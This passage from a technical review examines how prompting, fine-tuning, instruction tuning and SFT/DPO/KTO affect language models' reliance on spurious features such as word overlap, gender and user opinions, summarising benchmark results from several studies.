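Si and colleagues emphasize the drop in accuracy between the ordinary and the challenge dataset. For inference, GPT-3's accuracy dropped only 2.3 points from MNLI to HANS, compared with 12.0 for RoBERTa. But GPT-3 was also slightly less accurate than RoBERTa on HANS, so its smaller drop comes entirely from doing worse on MNLI. The PAWS result is much stronger evidence for the prompted model, which scored 34 points higher than RoBERTa. Even so, its accuracy of 73.7 percent is not far above the roughly 69 percent that a model would get on the Quora part of PAWS by always answering "not a paraphrase".

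Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared prompted and fine-tuned models of the same size. They adapted each of seven pretrained OPT models, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, both by putting 16 examples from MNLI or RTE in the prompt and by fine-tuning on 16 such examples. They repeated this with ten random samples and tested the models on the part of HANS about general word overlap. The table shows the fine-tuned model's average accuracy on HANS minus the prompted model's, in percentage points, for each size.

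| Parameters | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 1 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Fine-tuning was clearly better at two model sizes and about equal to prompting at the others. When the models compared differ in size, either method can appear better. On RTE, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 350-million one by 9 points, and the fine-tuned 30-billion model beat the prompted 350-million one by the same margin. Fine-tuning also did better with Pythia, another model family, by 8 points at 6.9 billion parameters and 6 points at 12 billion.

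Mosbach and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that fine-tuning was better than prompting even at 30 billion parameters. That conclusion depends on picking the saved copy of each fine-tuned model that did best on HANS, which gives fine-tuning an advantage. The figures in the table come from copies picked by their scores on RTE or MNLI. However, they found that 50 examples from a challenge dataset are enough to tell good copies from bad ones, so a developer who knows which shortcut to worry about could make the same choice with little data.

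The same experiment on paraphrases is less informative, because most models did worse on QQP itself than if they had always given the more common answer. The inference results also have limits. The small models were close to chance on HANS under both methods, so the differences at those sizes are near zero, and the single accuracy for HANS doesn't separate entailments from non-entailments.

Size can also make prompted models more robust. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested four sizes of InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of GPT-3, on sentiment classification. It used labels unrelated to the task, so the models had to infer what each label meant from 16 examples. When the examples and the test reviews both came from the film-review dataset SST-2, the smallest model scored 80 percent and the largest 93 percent. When the test reviews came from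 another dataset, the smallest model's score fell to 54 percent, while the largest model's stayed at 93 percent. None of these models was fine-tuned on the target data, so avoiding such fine-tuning was not enough to make the smallest model robust.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger fine-tuned models are more robust. Awadalla and colleagues found no strong relationship between size and effective robustness in BERT and GPT-2. Mosbach and colleagues point out that this comparison stopped at 1.5 billion parameters, whereas most of the improvement in their own results appeared above that size.

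### Training on the target dataset

The clearest evidence that training on the target dataset makes a model less robust comes from a smaller experiment by Awadalla and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT models of more than a billion parameters on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD questions. Increasing the number of questions from 16 to 1,024 lowered the models' effective robustness. Size and pretraining can't explain this change, because each comparison uses the same model.

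A model can lose effective robustness while becoming more accurate on other datasets. The models improved on SQuAD as they trained on more of it, so the trend predicted higher scores on the other datasets too. A model that gains 10 points on SQuAD but only 2 on the others can therefore lose effective robustness. This may explain why Mosbach and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their larger models became more accurate on HANS when they increased the number of training examples to 128.

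How a model produces its answer also affects its robustness. Fine-tuning a model to mark the answer in the passage requires a new output layer, which starts with random weights. Awadalla and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were more robust when they kept their original output layer and generated the answer as text. Mosbach and colleagues likewise got better results on HANS by keeping the original layer. Some of the harm that researchers attribute to fine-tuning may therefore come from adding a new layer. T5, T0 and Flan-T5 all generate text, so this problem shouldn't affect comparisons among them.

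Short training can also make fine-tuning look worse than it is. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) confirms that longer training improves BERT's HANS score. Weber and colleagues stopped training their RoBERTa models as soon as one pass through the training data brought no improvement on validation data, which may have been too early for the models to learn from minority examples.

More recent work still finds no general advantage for prompting. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning in 18 open models, using artificial languages so that the researchers could control how the test data differed from the training data. Fine-tuning was usually better on the language used in training. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and both worked only if the language was close to the training language.

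Newer models can still learn spurious features during fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 to choose among five diagnoses. Some training cases included an early suggestion, which was right 70 percent of the time but added no medical evidence. The fine-tuned model diagnosed 65.8 percent of test cases correctly without a suggestion and 37.0 percent of the same cases with a misleading one. The untuned model might have followed such suggestions too, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from fine-tuning.

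### Spurious features in the prompt

A model can learn a shortcut from the examples in its prompt if the pattern is strong enough. Si and colleagues tested this on WinoBias, the dataset in which a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy in percent on the harder sentence type, with 16 examples in the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Test fits stereotype | Test contradicts stereotype | Gap |
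|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 89.2 | 81.1 | 8.1 |
| All of the harder type, fitting stereotypes | 93.4 | 42.4 | 51.0 |
| All of the harder type, contradicting stereotypes | 50.8 | 80.8 | −30.0 |

GPT-3 relied heavily on stereotypes when every example in the prompt fit one, and tended to choose the opposite answer when every example contradicted one. Its weights were the same in every case. Prompt examples had little effect in Weber and colleagues' experiments because random examples from a large dataset rarely contain such a consistent pattern, so their result doesn't show that prompting protects a model from spurious features in general.

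*DecodingTrust* (2023) reports similar results for natural language inference. Its prompts included examples in which one sentence pattern from HANS always had the same answer. GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead than GPT-4. On one pattern, GPT-3.5 got worse while GPT-4 improved, but on another, GPT-4's answers became completely biased.

### Instruction tuning

Only the comparison between LLaMA and Alpaca isolates instruction tuning, since both have the same pretrained weights and sizes and received the same kinds of prompts. Alpaca's slopes were slightly closer to 1, so instruction tuning may have made the models a little less sensitive to the examples. The much larger difference between RoBERTa and either LLaMA or Alpaca can't come from instruction tuning, because LLaMA had none.

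The result for Alpaca may not apply to T0 or Flan-T5. Alpaca was tuned on instructions and answers that a language model generated, not on the datasets Weber and colleagues used in their tests, so this tuning gave it little opportunity to learn those datasets' accidental patterns. T0 and Flan-T5 were trained on existing datasets, including some of those used in the tests. Flan-T5 could therefore have learned such patterns for all three tasks, and T0 for paraphrases.

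Even when Flan-T5 is tested with a prompt, it has already been trained on the target data. Of T0 and Flan-T5, only T0 resembles Alpaca in not having been trained on SQuAD. Mosbach and colleagues left Flan-T5 out because its extra supervised training would have made it hard to tell whether instruction tuning or the method of adaptation was responsible for a result.

Their paper also mentions an experiment by other researchers in which T0, fine-tuned on a few examples, did better than prompted GPT-3. That experiment measured only in-distribution accuracy, so it can't show whether the fine-tuning made T0 rely more on shortcuts.

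### Prompted models on HANS

Prompted models can rely heavily on word overlap even when they aren't fine-tuned on MNLI for the test. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested chat models with no examples, with three random MNLI examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives percent accuracy on the HANS pairs whose hypothesis is a continuous part of the premise. Each cell lists accuracy on entailments first, then on non-entailments, where the shortcut fails.

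| Model | No examples | Three examples | No examples, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.8 / 73.5 | 91.3 / 71.3 | 98.0 / 61.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.6 / 58.3 | 91.3 / 23.3 | 65.3 / 59.3 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 99.7 / 6.0 | 87.3 / 12.4 | 52.5 / 56.8 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 61.6 / 53.8 | 99.8 / 3.1 | 69.6 / 44.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.9 / 73.9 | 73.3 / 57.7 | 83.7 / 63.5 |

With no examples, LLaMA2-Chat-13B showed almost the same pattern as the BERT models of 2019. LLaMA2-Chat-70B showed a similar pattern when given three examples, although the examples almost certainly contained no evidence for the overlap rule. The model was not answering "entailment" to everything, since it scored 57.8 percent on a balanced MNLI sample, where doing so would score 33 percent. The examples probably brought out a tendency the model had already learned.

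Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts with these two kinds of prompt. LLaMA2-Chat's results fit that conclusion when the prompt includes examples, but without examples the 70-billion-parameter version had a much smaller gap than the 13-billion-parameter one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap in several cases, most of all for LLaMA2-Chat-13B, but widened it for GPT-4 on these pairs.

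In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested newer models without instruction tuning, from the Llama 3.1 (up to 405 billion parameters) and Mistral families. The models did badly on HANS with no examples, improved greatly with one, and stopped improving at around ten. Larger models also did better. Models without instruction tuning probably need examples to show what kind of answer is expected, which a chat model can learn from the instruction. But the paper reports only one accuracy for all of HANS, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the models relied less on overlap.

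They also checked whether models might have seen HANS in pretraining, and found almost no text from it in the training data for two models they built themselves. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out exposure in models trained on other data.

Much stronger models have since replaced these models. In the 2025 tests on logical arguments described earlier, the best models were almost equally accurate whether or not the conclusion was believable, so the leading models of 2026 may also have small gaps on HANS. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared prompting and fine-tuning the same current model on HANS, with separate scores for entailments and non-entailments.

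## Spurious features learned during and after instruction tuning

Training an instruction-tuned model further on a single task usually raises accuracy, but the effect on its reliance on spurious features depends mostly on the training data. In experiments from 2026, a few thousand skewed examples made instruction-tuned models rely heavily on a feature they had barely used before, while a few thousand balanced examples removed a strong existing reliance.

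### Flan-T5 as a starting point

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and Flan-T5 on individual tasks, and also tested Flan-T5 without further training. Some of the datasets were in Flan-T5's training mixture, including SQuAD version 2, RTE and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). Five were new to it: the inference datasets WANLI and MedNLI, CondaQA (reading comprehension with negation), PubmedQA (questions about medical research) and CxC (rating how similar two texts are).

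Fine-tuning from Flan-T5 gave equal or better results than fine-tuning from T5 on both groups of datasets. Flan-T5 without further training sometimes beat fine-tuned T5, usually on tasks with little training data. On the five new datasets, fine-tuning also took fewer steps from Flan-T5 than from T5 and usually reached higher peak performance. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a developer who starts from Flan-T5 may therefore need less data for the new task. Part of this advantage probably arises because Flan-T5 had already been trained on MNLI and other inference datasets before fine-tuning on WANLI and MedNLI.

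The experiment measured performance on ordinary test sets, not reliance on spurious features. Faster learning could increase or reduce that reliance. A model that can already do the task makes fewer errors in training, so learning a shortcut would correct fewer errors. Using less data might also help, because Awadalla and colleagues found that GPT models lost effective robustness as they trained on more SQuAD questions. But stopping training sooner also gives the model less time to learn from the minority examples, and BERT needed several passes over the data to do this in Bandel and colleagues' experiments.

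### The same models before and after single-task training

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, measured reliance in six instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. They tested each model as it was, after fine-tuning on one task with a strong spurious feature, and after fine-tuning on balanced data for the same task. They used two tasks:

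- In occupation classification, the model reads a short biography and decides whether the person is an attorney or a paralegal. The spurious feature is gender. In the skewed training set of 2,000 biographies, 95 percent of the attorneys are men and 95 percent of the paralegals are women.
- In math grading, the model decides whether a worked solution is correct. The spurious feature is the user's opinion, in a sentence at the end of the prompt. In the skewed training set of 3,500 solutions, "I think this solution is incorrect" follows 95 percent of the incorrect solutions and 5 percent of the correct ones. The other solutions come with a sentence saying that the user thinks the solution is correct or is unsure.

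The researchers then tested the models on data with the same pattern as the skewed training set (matched) and on data with the opposite pattern (reversed). Both test sets contain the same biographies and solutions, with only the gender or the opinion changed, so a difference in scores can't come from one set having harder questions, as it can with Prediction bias.

The table gives AUROC scores averaged over the six models. For the biographies, AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen paralegal as more likely to be a paralegal than a randomly chosen attorney. Random guessing would score 0.5. In both tasks, a model that used only the spurious feature would score 0.95 on the matched data and 0.05 on the reversed data.

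| Task | Further training | Matched | Reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | none | 0.814 | 0.762 | 0.052 |
| Occupation | skewed data | 0.992 | 0.378 | 0.614 |
| Occupation | balanced data | 0.956 | 0.945 | 0.011 |
| Math grading | none | 0.948 | 0.113 | 0.835 |
| Math grading | skewed data | 0.964 | 0.077 | 0.887 |
| Math grading | balanced data | 0.786 | 0.791 | −0.005 |

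Skewed fine-tuning made the models rely heavily on gender, when they had relied on it only slightly before, even though about 100 of the 2,000 training examples contradicted the pattern. This result comes from models trained only to produce the answer. Models that also learned to predict the text of the biographies relied on gender even more, with scores of 0.988 and 0.271. On a third test set, where gender was unrelated to occupation, the models trained on skewed data scored 0.793, barely above the 0.789 that models scored without further training. Balanced fine-tuning raised this score to 0.950.

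Before further training, the models grading math relied on the user's opinion almost as much as if they had ignored the mathematics. Balanced fine-tuning removed this reliance and, when the opinion was unrelated to the right answer, raised the score from 0.549 to 0.788. Training on a single task corrected a fault that broad instruction tuning had left in place or even caused. Matton and colleagues did not test the models before instruction tuning, so we can't tell which from their results. However, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* found that base models almost never follow such cues.

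A short calculation shows why the balance of the data has such a large effect. If the spurious feature and the relevant content are independent once the label is known, the best classifier for the training data adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for each value *s* of the feature:

λ(*s*) = ln[P(*s* | paralegal) / P(*s* | attorney)]

With the skewed data, the logarithm of the ratio is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, for a woman and −2.9 for a man. If the rest of a biography suggests a 30 percent chance that the person is a paralegal, the classifier's estimate is 89 percent for a woman and 2 percent for a man. With balanced data, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so gender doesn't change the estimate.

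The experiment uses an unusually strong pattern and then reverses it completely, so the differences are larger than most users would see. It also trains each version only once.

They found that users can reduce a model's reliance on a known feature without retraining it, by averaging its predictions over versions of the input with each value of the feature. For the occupation models trained on skewed data, this raised the score on reversed data from 0.378 to 0.945, the same as fine-tuning on balanced data. For math grading without further training, it raised the score from 0.113 to only 0.609. Averaging removes the influence of the user's opinion but doesn't make a model better at checking mathematics.

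### Fine-tuning with no counterexamples

In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on film reviews in which a spurious feature perfectly predicted the label. They added the same marker to the start of every negative training review and to none of the positive ones. In the test set, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews had the marker.

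Accuracy on this test fell from about 88 percent before fine-tuning to about 51 percent afterward. The fine-tuned models were correct on roughly 93 percent of reviews where the marker pointed to the right answer and 10 percent of those where it pointed to the wrong one, a gap of 83 points, up from about zero before fine-tuning. The models learned this shortcut even though they could already judge the reviews from their text.

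Sun and Troitskii also fine-tuned three models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on unaltered versions of MNLI, QQP, a fact-checking dataset and a dataset of toxic comments. To reduce the models' reliance on spurious features afterward, they subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, split the difference into components with singular value decomposition, and kept only the largest. This narrowed the gap between groups by 23 to 68 percent, depending on the model and dataset, and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. These are best cases, because for each model and dataset they reported the cutoff that narrowed the gap most while keeping the accuracy loss under 2 points.

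Removing nearly all of the changes from fine-tuning reversed the direction of some gaps. In those cases, the original instruction-tuned model probably relied little or not at all on the spurious feature that the fine-tuned model used.

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) did nearly the opposite and blocked the largest component. They studied a broader side effect of training on narrow data, in which a property shared by the training examples appears in a model's answers on other subjects. For example, training on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users shifted a model's answers on unrelated political topics to the right. Blocking the largest component during a second round of training reduced this shift by more than half and improved the financial advice.

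The two methods may work on different kinds of spurious features. A political slant that runs through a whole dataset shifts the weights in one consistent direction, while a pattern like word overlap in MNLI may have weaker and more scattered effects. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also used a different training method, in which they trained only a small set of added weights. A developer therefore can't assume that either method will remove an unknown spurious feature.

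Developers can also describe the right approach in words during training. Gao and colleagues tried this on their diagnosis task. After ordinary fine-tuning, LLaMA 3.1's accuracy on cases with a misleading suggestion was 37.0 percent. Their method paired each training case with a good principle (treat suggestions as hypotheses) and, separately, with a bad one. It rewarded the model for answering correctly after the good principle and penalized it for answering correctly after the bad one. Accuracy rose to 45.2 percent, still far below the 68.2 percent the same model reached without a suggestion. When they put both principles in one instruction and told the model which to follow, accuracy fell to 20.7 percent.

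### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO

All the experiments so far trained models to reproduce right answers. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared this method with two others that developers use after instruction tuning:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the right answer to each prompt more probable.
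- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.
- Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single answers labeled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

The researchers applied each method to instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The tasks were answering questions about a document, solving school math problems, and following instructions such as "Write exactly 2 sentences". Either 10 or 90 percent of the training examples had a spurious pattern, mostly in the answers rather than the inputs. For example, the right answers in one dataset contained a date even when the question didn't call for one.

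The table gives accuracy in percent on ordinary test data, averaged over the three models. In each cell, the first number is for 10 percent spurious examples and the second for 90 percent.

| Task and pattern in the right answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: contain a certain word | 46.6 / 46.9 | 30.5 / 30.7 | 31.1 / 30.6 |
| Documents: contain a date | 39.9 / 42.3 | 31.1 / 30.2 | 30.4 / 31.7 |
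| Documents: come from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9 / 32.0 | 30.5 / 30.1 | 30.2 / 29.0 |
| Documents: are always "no answer" | 46.5 / 10.8 | 30.9 / 28.4 | 30.7 / 20.0 |
| Math: contain a certain common word | 55.1 / 56.7 | 77.5 / 78.1 | 80.2 / 80.7 |
| Math: lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 / 64.3 | 78.7 / 77.9 | 80.0 / 75.1 |
| Instructions: use a vocabulary of three words | 38.5 / 32.9 | 40.1 / 37.1 | 38.4 / 39.9 |

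SFT did best on documents, and DPO and KTO did best on math. The main exception was the "no answer" pattern, where SFT fell from first place to last with 90 percent spurious examples. The 70-billion-parameter model did worst of the three, at 7.0 percent. KTO also went from last to first on the instruction task in the table. On two other instruction tasks, which required every sentence to end with a particular word, SFT and KTO stayed below 1 percent and DPO reached at most 13.3 percent.

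Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task and the type of spurious pattern. But most of the differences between methods were already present with 10 percent spurious examples, so they may have more to do with how well each method teaches the task than with shortcuts. The change in accuracy from 10 to 90 percent is a better measure of the pattern's effect. DPO was the most stable by that measure, with average accuracy never changing by more than 3 points.

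DPO may have been steady because it changed the models less. Its learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, was about a seventh of SFT's. KTO's was a quarter of SFT's, and KTO made one pass through the data while SFT made three. The study doesn't report the models' scores before this training, so it doesn't show how much each method changed them.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the models learned some of these patterns, because a model could add an unnecessary date to every answer and still be right. The "no answer" pattern lowered accuracy more because following it makes most answers wrong. A stable score in the table therefore doesn't mean that the model didn't learn the pattern.

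### Sentence patterns linked to a subject

An instruction-tuned model used without further training doesn't learn new spurious features, but it may already have learned some from its instruction data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies one kind, in which a model links a sentence's sequence of parts of speech to a subject area and answers according to that sequence.

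Their example is the question "Where is Paris located?", to which the right answer is "France". The words "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" follow the same pattern but make no sense. A model that still answers "France" may be responding to the pattern together with the name, or it may have memorized that Paris goes with France. To separate these explanations, the researchers also put the same names into sentence patterns that belong to another subject. The model should still give the same answer if it memorized the pair, but not if its answer depends on the pattern.

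For a controlled test, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own sentence pattern. The wording was deliberately vague (one thing "has a fundamental association with" another), so that only the pattern would indicate the subject. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of facts the instruction-tuned versions completed correctly, first with the fact's own sentence pattern and then with a pattern from another subject.

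| Wording | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 93 / 42 | 92 / 51 | 94 / 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 / 40 | 91 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 / 41 | 90 / 49 | 93 / 56 |
| Random words, same pattern | 24 / 25 | 22 / 27 | 13 / 24 |
| Paraphrase with a different pattern | 53 / 44 | 75 / 63 | 84 / 50 |

With the wording used in training, accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the sentence came from another subject. But replacing words with their antonyms made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same. Versions of OLMo-2 without instruction tuning behaved similarly.

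Some of the drop could come from combining a fact with any unfamiliar sentence pattern. The paraphrases roughly show how much, because they also change the pattern but keep the subject. The smallest model got 53 percent right with a paraphrase and 42 percent with another subject's sentence, a difference of 11 points. For the largest model the difference was 44 points (84 and 40 percent), so a misleading pattern seems to have harmed it much more than an unfamiliar one. Accuracy was low with random words even when the pattern was right, so these models needed more than the sequence of parts of speech.

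Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in models they had not fine-tuned. They used instruction templates from FlanV2, the collection behind Flan-T5, for Sentiment140 (tweet sentiment) and E-SNLI (inference with explanations). The table gives percent accuracy with synonyms in the template, first in-domain and then cross-domain.

| Model | Sentiment140 | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85 / 48 | 61 / 46 |
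| GPT-4o-mini | 100 / 44 | 53 / 22 |
| GPT-4o | 69 / 36 | 44 / 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 / 33 | 84 / 81 |

Of these models, only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on the two datasets, so the drops for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini may have another cause.

The way the researchers sorted the templates also weakens this part of the evidence. They counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered that example correctly with it, and as cross-domain otherwise. A slightly reworded version of a template that failed will probably fail again, whatever the reason for the first failure. The drops therefore show that accuracy depends on the template, but not that a link between patterns and subjects causes them. OLMo-2 also scored only 15 percent on Sentiment140 when the in-domain templates contained random words, which suggests that it relied on particular words as well as on sentence patterns.

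The controlled experiment is stronger evidence, and it supports the earlier concern that Flan-T5 could learn a different shortcut for each dataset from the wording of its instructions. According to Longpre and colleagues, Flan-T5's developers varied not only the wording but also the position of the instruction, the separators between examples, and whether the prompt listed the possible answers. This should make it harder for a model to recognize a dataset by its format, but nobody appears to have tested whether it does. One test would be to give Flan-T5 its SQuAD questions in templates written for a different dataset and see whether its Prediction bias changes.
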